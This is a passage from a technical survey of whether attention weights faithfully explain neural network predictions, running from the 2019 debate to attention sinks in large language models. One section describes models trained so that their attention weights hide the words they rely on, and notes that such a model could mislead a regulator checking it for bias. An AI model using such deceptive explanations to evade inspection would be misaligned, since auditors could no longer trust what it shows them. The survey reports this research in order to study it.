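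### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation* with two premises. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

To test the first premise, they used two other measures of each word's importance. One was the gradient for each word, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the leave-one-out method, which deletes a word, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. They then compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about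 0 for unrelated ones.

The next table gives average values of τ, with a range where the two classes differed. The model in the last column has no recurrent encoder, so each annotation contains information about only one word.

| Task | Average length in words | LSTM: gradients | LSTM: leave-one-out | No recurrent encoder: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
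| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes, from hospital discharge summaries | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

The LSTM's attention weights agreed only weakly with either measure. They agreed much better without the recurrent encoder, and Jain and Wallace suspect that the encoder causes the weak agreement, because it mixes information from different words into each annotation.

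A low τ is not always a bad sign, however. Suppose only one of *n* words matters, attention ranks that word first, and the order of the others is random. The relevant word belongs to *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and both rankings agree on all of these. The other pairs cancel out on average, so

$$\tau = \frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}$$

If two rankings of n words agree on the top word and order the rest independently, their expected Kendall τ is 2/n. This is 0.11 for a sentence of 19 words and 0.01 for a review of 179. So if an output depends on a single word, that word could get the highest attention weight every time, and the τ between attention weights and a measure of word importance could still be close to zero.

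Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words can add noise to τ. They reply that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention, so noise can't easily be the whole explanation. But gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may agree even about the order of unimportant words. Jain and Wallace also concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words.

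Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, don't treat either leave-one-out or gradients as the truth about which words matter. Leave-one-out misses words that can stand in for each other, and their gradients leave out any influence a word has through the attention weights. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes a later comparison by Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among several standard explanation methods and concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion for judging them.

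### Different weights with the same output

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the annotations and the classifier fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

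One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The original weights emphasized "waste", while the alternative weights emphasized "was". With either set, the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map highlighting either one is misleading. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that produced nearly the same output.

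The structure of the classifier makes such alternatives easy to find. With two classes and a linear classifier, only one number from each annotation affects the output. Call it the evidence $z_j$. The probability of "positive" is then

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j z_j\Big)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns the classifier's internal value into a probability. Any weights that give the same weighted average of the evidence give the same output. An average film review in these data supplies 179 evidence values for a single sum, so there are many ways to reach the same total.

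The largest weight can't always be moved to another annotation without changing the output. Suppose one annotation has evidence of 6 and a weight of 0.84, and all the others have evidence of 0. The internal value is 5.04 and the probability is 0.994. Swapping this annotation's weight with another's weight of 0.04 lowers the internal value to 0.24 and the probability to 0.56. Moving a large weight without affecting the output therefore usually requires other annotations with similar evidence. Annotations may have similar evidence because the review repeats itself or because the encoder has copied information from one word into many of them.

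A confident prediction can also lose much of its evidence with little change in its probability. Lowering the internal value from 10 to 5 removes half the evidence but changes the probability by only 0.007, which is within the tolerance of 0.01.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and very different weights that gave the same output were hard to find, though they were easy to find when it predicted no diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few highly reliable words indicate the disease. The tissue slides had the same asymmetry between positive and negative labels. Changing the weights therefore had the effect Jain and Wallace expected of an explanation in the case that most resembles an output depending on a small part of the input.

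An example from their question-answering data, reproduced in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, shows the limits of this test. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model put its largest weight on the second "garden". Moving that weight to the first "garden" left the answer almost unchanged, as expected, since both are the same word.

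Suppose instead that the second "garden" were changed to "kitchen". A model that understood the question would answer "kitchen", and its original weights would have pointed to the word the answer depended on. Swapping weights can show that another annotation could have supplied the same answer, but it can't show which word the model used.

### Removing the annotations with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently applied a less demanding standard. They tested whether the weights correctly rank the annotations that the attention layer receives by their importance to the prediction, regardless of how the encoder produced those annotations. The encoder's mixing of information across input positions therefore could not explain a failure on this test.

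They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings on five- or ten-point scales. Some models attended directly to words. Others first combined words into sentences and then attended to the sentences, so zeroing a weight removed a whole sentence. The next table shows how often removing one sentence changed the predicted class in sentence-level models with a recurrent encoder.

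| Dataset | Sentence with the largest weight removed | Random other sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (ratings) | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon (ratings) | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp (ratings) | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the sentence with the largest attention weight changed the predicted class two to five times as often as removing a random one, so the weights contained some information about importance. Yet in at least 85 percent of cases, removing it left the predicted class unchanged. This is probably because, as Serrano and Smith suggest, a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. In that case, the most heavily weighted sentence is sufficient but not necessary, and its large weight isn't a mistake.

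They therefore also removed annotations one at a time until the predicted class changed, and compared different orders of removal. One order followed the attention weights, another the gradient, and a third the product of the two. The gradient here measures how much a little more weight on an annotation would raise the probability of the predicted class. They left out texts whose predicted class never changed, even after every annotation was removed, which excluded many predictions of a default class.

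Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the predicted class sooner than removing them at random, but removing them in gradient order usually changed it sooner still. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

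The number of removals alone is weak evidence against the weights. If five sentences of praise are each sufficient for the prediction, all five have to be removed to change it, even with a perfect ranking. Comparing removal orders gives stronger evidence, because the same repetition affects all of them. But the comparison favors the gradient in one respect, since a gradient, unlike an attention weight, distinguishes evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it.

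The following invented review has three sentences, and the model predicts "positive" if the weighted average of the evidence is above zero.

| Sentence | Weight | Evidence for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The average is 0.9, so the prediction is "positive". Removing the sentence with the most weight raises the average to 2.8, and removing the next one leaves it at 1, so the prediction stays the same. The gradient order starts with the second sentence, and removing that sentence lowers the average to −0.43, which changes the prediction. The weights accurately reflect how much of each sentence entered the average, but they are a poor guide to the reasons for the prediction.

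Real models also attend to evidence on both sides. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) describe a review that calls a film great but says it is "too bad" it isn't available on home video. The largest weights were on "great", "too" and "bad". Serrano and Smith acknowledge that the most heavily weighted annotations might have the most influence in pushing the model towards any class, which their test would not detect.

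The type of encoder again made a large difference. Models that attended to words after a recurrent encoder often kept the same predicted class until a very large share of their annotations had been removed. The class changed sooner when each annotation included only two neighbors on either side, and much sooner with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention order also did about as well as the gradient order, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the information from a few words over many annotations, which fits the low correlations that Jain and Wallace found with the LSTM.

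### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights on two grounds. First, attention weights are not free parameters. A part of the model computes them, and it is trained together with the classifier. Jain and Wallace had found a separate set of alternative weights for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them all. Jain and Wallace themselves say that their alternatives might be unlikely under the attention layer.

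The second objection is that attention weights can offer a valid explanation even if others exist. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection and answered that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should provide. If a review contains five sentences of praise, highlighting one identifies a sufficient reason for the verdict, but a reader who takes it for the only reason will wrongly expect the verdict to change if that sentence were removed.

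Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to train the same LSTM with equal weights on all annotations. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (which combines how many positive cases a model finds with how often its positive predictions are right) by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of them was 20 Newsgroups, which had produced the lowest values of τ.

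Training a model with equal attention weights shows whether a task requires learned weights, but a model trained with learned weights may use them even if the task doesn't require them. Vashishth and colleagues tested both possibilities on film reviews. A model trained with equal weights was only 0.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones after training reduced accuracy by 6.3 points, so the ordinary model did depend on its weights.

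For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the starting point alone changes the attention weights. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot when the diabetes model predicted no diabetes, which makes the very different alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. But differences between models don't show whether each model's weights are faithful to that model.

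The third test gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help a model that can't use context. The table gives F1 scores. The last column uses weights from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an LSTM to have misleading weights.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
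|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped in all four tasks and worked better than weights the simple model learned for itself. So trained weights are not arbitrary, and they seem to identify useful words. But this result mainly concerns the words and the labels, and it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. The LSTM also computes its weights after reading the whole text, so they could encode the label, as FRESH's selections could.

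To train the adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter started from an ordinary model *b* and trained a second model *a* to minimize

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions. The second rewards differences between their attention weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method produces one model that has to work for every text.

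The adversaries largely succeeded. On IMDB, one had an F1 score of 0.905, and its predicted probabilities differed from the ordinary model's by an average of only 0.022. The two models' attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.693. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasize that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had exaggerated how easily the weights can change, and that the adversary's weights were usually poor guides for the simple model. On IMDB, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. Still, they say the adversaries should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention weights.

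Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using a trained adversary as evidence against faithfulness assumes that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful. The two classifiers in the earlier example, with thresholds of −0.25 and 1, gave the same answer to every input in the task but depended on the foreground segment in different classes. Similarly, an adversary may take its evidence from different annotations than the ordinary model does, and each model's weights could be faithful to that model. Showing that weights are unfaithful requires a model that depends on words its own weights leave out.

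### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built such models. They selected words that a model needs for high accuracy and added a penalty for attending to them:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big)$$

Here *I* is the set of selected words. The penalty is zero if they have no weight and grows without limit as their total weight approaches one.

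In one task, the model had to identify a person's gender from a biography, and the label depended entirely on the pronouns. In another, it had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, using data in which gender helped to predict the profession. In the third, it had to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Each review had an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia added to it, and the selected words were all those in the review itself. In the table, "weight" means the percentage of attention on the selected words.

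| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy, weight | With the penalty: accuracy, weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3 | 100, 96.8 | 100, below 0.000001 |
| Gender, no encoder | 66.8 | 100, 99.2 | 99.2, 0.8 |
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4, 50.3 | 96.7, below 0.01 |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9, 77.7 | 61.0, 0.07 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8, 59.0 | 90.6, below 0.001 |

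The gender task provides the clearest evidence. No model could be 100 percent accurate without using the pronouns, yet the LSTM gave them almost no weight. It had moved their information into other annotations before applying attention, so it was still more than 99 percent accurate when Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on pronouns to zero.

The model without an encoder couldn't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the pronouns' weights were zero. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights. If nothing else changed, the vectors would have to be 124 times as long to contribute as much at a weight of 0.8 percent as at 99.2 percent.

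The penalty didn't always work. On the sentiment task, it lowered the LSTM's accuracy by almost 16 points. With BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of attention, it hid the model's use of the whole review with almost no loss of accuracy, even though Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the review and the added sentence. In English–German translation, reducing the weight on the aligned source words from 20.6 to 7.0 percent lowered the BLEU score only from 24.4 to 23.7. In some models for simpler tasks, such as reversing a sequence, the weights had shifted by one or two positions. Koehn and Knowles had found a similar shift in German–English translation that no one had tried to cause.

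Pruthi and colleagues also showed heat maps from the occupation models to three graduate students. The students thought that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw the ordinary weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. When asked how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, they rated the manipulated weights 2.67 out of 4 and the ordinary weights 3. A company could therefore use a model manipulated in this way to mislead a regulator who checks for bias by inspecting attention weights.

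These results refute the idea that attention weights must show what a model uses. Repetition or a lack of decisive words can't explain them, since the gender labels depended on pronouns that made up only a small part of each text. However, the models had been rewarded for keeping attention weight off the pronouns. With ordinary training, 97 to 99 percent of the weight fell on these clearly marked words that determined the label.

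### One text or two

The early experiments concentrated on classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues (a different group from Vashisht and Ramaswamy) argued that attention matters least in such tasks, and compared them with translation and tasks on pairs of texts. In inference, which uses pairs, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

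| Task | Ordinary attention | Trained with equal weights | Equal weights imposed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Restaurant and shop reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Translation (Multi30k, BLEU) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to a prediction. With the original weights, people usually said they were, both for film reviews and for simple questions about a short text. After the weights were shuffled, the models were still right on 84 percent of the reviews but only 24 percent of the questions. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights reflect a model's reasoning on pairs of texts but not on single texts.

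The fall to 33.9 percent on SNLI shows that the weights carry essential information, but not that the most heavily weighted words explain the answer. In their model, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's annotations, and the second sentence affects the output only through the weights. With equal weights, the classifier has no access to the second sentence and can do little better than guess among three answers. Jain and Wallace had also found a τ of only 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI and 0.20 on the CNN questions, no higher than for single texts, although a low τ is inconclusive for the reasons above.

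Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing attention on a single text to a gate. They say the weights can't be interpreted as attention because each annotation's score depends only on that annotation and on parameters shared by all texts. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the best attention layer for single-location regression also scores each token without a second text, and its weight on each token is exactly the probability that the token is the relevant one.

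A better explanation is that in some tasks, each output depends on a small part of the input, and that part varies. The sentiment of a review is often apparent from many of its words, so a plain average works nearly as well as learned weights. But a question about a text makes only one fact relevant, and another question can make a different fact relevant. In translation, the relevant source word changes with every output word. A fixed average can't select the relevant part, so models for question answering and translation need attention to work well.

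### Telling the negative results apart

Suppose a text classifier puts 90 percent of its attention weight on one annotation. The next table shows whether the prediction would change in each of three tests, for five possible situations. In the last test, the researcher replaces the word at the highlighted position and reruns the whole model, including the encoder.

| What the prediction depends on | Weight moved to another annotation | Highlighted annotation removed | Highlighted word replaced |
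|---|---|---|---|
| The highlighted word, found only in its own annotation | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The highlighted word, copied into many annotations | Same | Same | Changes |
| Another word, copied into many annotations | Same | Same | Same |
| Any one of several words, including the highlighted one | Same, if moved to another of these words | Same | Same |
| No particular word, because the class is the default | Same | Same | Same |

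Swapping weights and removing annotations give the same negative result in the last four rows, but the heat map highlights the wrong word only in the third row. It is correct in the second row and incomplete in the fourth, and in the fifth there is no small segment for it to show.

Replacing the highlighted word separates the second row from the third, but separating the third from the fourth or fifth requires replacing other words, both alone and in combination. If changing one unhighlighted word changes the prediction, the heat map has left out a word the prediction depends on. If the prediction changes only when several words change together, each of them may have been sufficient on its own. The text should still read naturally after each replacement, since a strange sentence can affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to the replaced word.

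By this standard, only Pruthi and colleagues clearly show unfaithful weights among these studies. Jain and Wallace, and also Serrano and Smith, found better results without recurrent encoders, which strongly suggests that mixing makes ordinary weights misleading about words. But the many texts that kept their label after a shuffle or a single removal could belong to any of the last four rows.

Pandey and colleagues later described the studies by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter as subjective. That description is unfair, because both papers report many measurements. But unlike with the mosaics, the researchers in these studies did not know in advance which segment of a text was the foreground.

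### Later reviews of the debate

Reviews have generally not taken a side. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the dispute unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* concludes that attention offers no guarantee that holds for every task. Kadem and Zheng (2026) see attention as a partial but valuable signal, and recommend using the weights to form hypotheses and then testing them by intervening in the model.

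Bibal and colleagues reviewed the literature that followed the first two papers. They found that researchers often based their claims on one or two tasks and used different kinds of network, which makes the results hard to compare. They also consider the evaluation of faithfulness an open question. People can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, and the gradient-based methods often used as a reference can mislead.

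Bibal and colleagues also cover work that questions the debate itself. Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate their effect from that of the rest of the model. Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention to explain predictions when other methods are designed specifically to measure how important each input is. Bibal and colleagues answer that models learn attention anyway, so it would be convenient if it also explained their predictions. They add that the debate has led to better designs.

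Several of these designs address the mixing of words. Mohankumar and colleagues made an LSTM's annotations more distinct, and Tutek and Šnajder trained networks to keep each annotation close to the word it represents. Both groups reported more faithful weights, which supports the suspicion that recurrent encoders caused much of the unfaithfulness.

Bibal and colleagues also recommend training attention to match words that people have highlighted, and they cite studies in which this improved accuracy. Such training should make the weights more plausible, but Pruthi and colleagues' experiments show that training can change the weights without changing which words the model uses. A classifier could learn to give "terrible" a high weight because people highlighted it, while still basing its prediction on something else in the review.

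## Attention in transformers and large language models

Most of the models in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer, so each prediction came with one set of weights. A transformer has a separate set for every head at every token, so selective dependence becomes the claim that a head's result at one token depends on only a few of the vectors it can attend to. This can be true of every head in a model even when the final output depends on the whole text.

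### From sparse steps to a dense output

Suppose that in every layer, each position takes in information from just four others. Its vector can then contain information from four tokens after one layer, 16 after two, and 4⁶, or 4,096, after six. A plot of the last layer's attention weights would still show only four bright squares for each position.

Stacking layers also makes it harder to define the right segment. Mosaics have correct labels and most translated words have a known source word, but a head in the middle of a model has no correct output of its own. Training gives it whatever function helps the later layers, so researchers have to work out what the head does before they can check whether it attends to the right token.

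The final output may still depend on a small part of the input. If a user asks for a phone number that appears once in a long document, the digits in the answer depend on one short passage, no matter how many tokens the layers combine. As with the text classifiers, finding which part the output depends on requires changing the input and rerunning the whole model.

### Vectors that mix several tokens

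From the second layer on, a weight on the position of "cat" applies to a vector that may contain information from much of the sentence. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied this problem on a task where one word determines the answer. Their model received a sentence up to its verb and had to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because "key" is singular, even though the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural.

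They proposed a correction called attention rollout. Each layer adds the result of attention to the vector it received, so rollout treats every new vector as half old vector and half attended information:

$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix *I* represents the half that stays in place. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all the layers:

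$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Rollout computes the entry $R_{ij}$ by adding up the strengths of all paths by which information could travel from input token *j* to position *i*. The strength of a path is the product of the weights of its steps.

Suppose that in the first of two layers, "to" puts all its weight on "key", and "cabinets" puts all its weight on itself. In the second layer, "cabinets" puts all its weight on "to". A plot of the second layer's weights shows no connection between "cabinets" and "key". Rollout divides the final vector at "cabinets" into 0.25 for "key", 0.25 for "to" and 0.5 for "cabinets".

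A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow that could pass from each input token to a given position. To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They calculated rank correlations between these changes and the scores for the special token that the classifier uses.

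| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.71, but the raw weights in the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69. Each vector in the first layer still belongs to a single word, which suggests that mixing is the main reason the raw weights did so badly in later layers.

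Abnar and Zuidema also describe a sentence that the model got wrong. Rollout and flow gave high scores to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, and replacing that noun with a singular one reversed the model's answer. The scores were therefore implausible but apparently faithful, though this is a single example.

The correction worked much less well on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. In its last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Both the models and the tasks differ in many ways. Whether a verb is singular or plural depends on one noun, while many words in a review can express its sentiment, so there may be no clear order of importance for any method to recover.

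Rollout also relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that every layer keeps half of each old vector, and it ignores the small networks that process each position between attention steps. When information reaches a position by two paths whose effects cancel out, rollout still adds them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could pass information on, and warns against equating it with what happens to the model's vectors.

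### Large weights on small vectors

A token's contribution depends on the size of its vector as well as on its weight, as in the example of "the black cat". Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head at position *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position *j* after the head has applied its value and output matrices. They proposed measuring each token's contribution by its length:

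$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.01, its contribution has a length of 0.009. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1, about 11 times as much. An ordinary attention plot would show the first token as nine times as important as the second.

This happens in BERT, which inserts a separator token between passages of text. Earlier researchers had found that many heads put large weights on this token, although changing those weights had little effect on BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia and found a correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the length of its vector, so the separator tended to contribute least to the output of the heads that attended to it most. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for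 commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but rarity had almost no correlation with the attention weight, so a plot of the weights would not show this effect. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also got more accurate word alignments from the weighted lengths than from the weights alone.

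The length of a vector leaves out its direction, so two long contributions can cancel each other out, and a long vector may not affect later layers if it points in a direction they don't use. Weighted lengths also cover only one layer at a time, so a large contribution from the position of "cat" may consist mostly of information from other words. Rollout tracks information across layers but leaves out the lengths.

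### Attention sinks

In language models that generate text, the most extreme mismatch between weight and contribution is usually at the first token, often a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this marker in a typical prompt. About 80 percent of the model's heads have a sink, which they define as an average weight above 0.3 on the first token.

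One reason is that a head's weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the first token as the place where models learn to put the excess weight. The first token works for this because every later token can attend to it. The first token itself can attend only to itself, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes, attention never brings new information into its vector.

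Attention sinks have little to do with the meaning of the text. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites earlier work that found them even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token starts low and jumps at around the second layer, where the length of that token's vector also rises sharply. The head computes the token's key and value from this vector, and the value can be small even when the vector is long.

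Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that uses the start marker as a sink. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head changes a token's vector substantially in the first case and hardly at all in the second. A large weight on the start marker therefore indicates that the previous token was not an apostrophe, but it doesn't indicate which word the model used.

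They argue that sinks also limit how much tokens mix. With many layers and long texts, repeated averaging can make the vectors at different positions nearly identical. Their theorem limits how strongly a small change to input token *i* can affect the final vector at position *j*:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

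*C* is a constant that depends on the layers, and each $\bar\alpha$ is the total weight of the heads on one step of a path, plus a term for the vector that the layer passes on unchanged. As in rollout, the sum runs over all paths from *i* to *j*. The expression is an upper bound on a token's influence, and the actual influence may be far lower. The derivation also leaves out any effect the token has by changing the attention weights.

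Attention weight on the start marker reduces the maximum weight that any other token can receive. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a text and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also found stronger attention sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, as their theory predicts.

Leave-one-out, a standard test of importance, can mislead when applied to a sink. If a head puts 80 percent of its weight on the marker, deleting the marker multiplies every other weight by five. The output may change a great deal, so the test would rank the marker as important even though it supplied no information about the text. The marker is important in one sense, because it keeps the other contributions small.

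Sinks also distort rollout. Suppose every position puts 80 percent of its weight on the start marker in each of six layers. Rollout attributes half of each vector to its own position and 80 percent of the other half to the marker, which leaves 60 percent for the other tokens after one layer and 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, after six. The marker gets a score of about 95 percent even if its value vectors are almost zero. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favor early tokens in models of this kind and would need an adjustment.

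Not everyone agrees that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which they encode global information that affects the output. In a text model that always starts with the same marker, the marker's vector is the same every time, so it can't encode information about the particular text. In vision-language models, however, some sinks are image patches, and an image encoder that isn't restricted to earlier tokens can gather information about the whole picture in one patch.

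Changing the architecture can remove most of the effect. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues multiplied the output of attention by learned gates between 0 and 1, which reduced the share of attention on the first token from 47 percent to under 5 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses such gates. The gate lets a head produce almost nothing without a sink, but a plot of the attention weights leaves out the gate, as it does for Xu and colleagues' captioning model.

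### Moving attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether more attention to a kind of token leads to the expected change in behavior. They had found signs that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help some models keep track of context. They therefore added a constant δ to the score of each such token, in every layer and head, before the softmax:

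$$\alpha' = \text{softmax}(\text{scores} + \delta \cdot \text{function token})$$

At the strongest setting, δ = 2, the average weight on a function token five positions back rose by 16 to 24 percent. These percentages are relative to a small initial weight. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

The expected change in behavior did not occur. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but that result comes from only two runs.

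Dangal and Shakya's test has an important gap. They checked only at a distance of five tokens that the weights had moved, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. The shift was also modest. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, but in a single head where function tokens hold half the weight, adding 2 to all their scores would raise each of their weights by only 76 percent.

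Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. But that information can reach later tokens only through attention. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that increasing the attention weight on these tokens beyond what the model learned brings no further benefit. It doesn't show whether the model relied on the original weights.

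A second experiment compared attention with memory for facts. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the researchers recorded how often the model ranked the right name above the other three. By chance, it would do so about 25 percent of the time.

| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
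| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

In these results, the model whose attention fell least remembered best. The decline in attention would predict that order, though Dangal and Shakya present the results as the opposite of what it would predict. Three models are too few to establish a link, but they are not evidence against one. There is stronger evidence against a link within OPT-1.3B, where success rose from 36 percent at a distance of 10 tokens to 84 percent at 80 even as average attention fell. However, the spacing between the facts also changed with distance, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

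### Similar attention, different dependence

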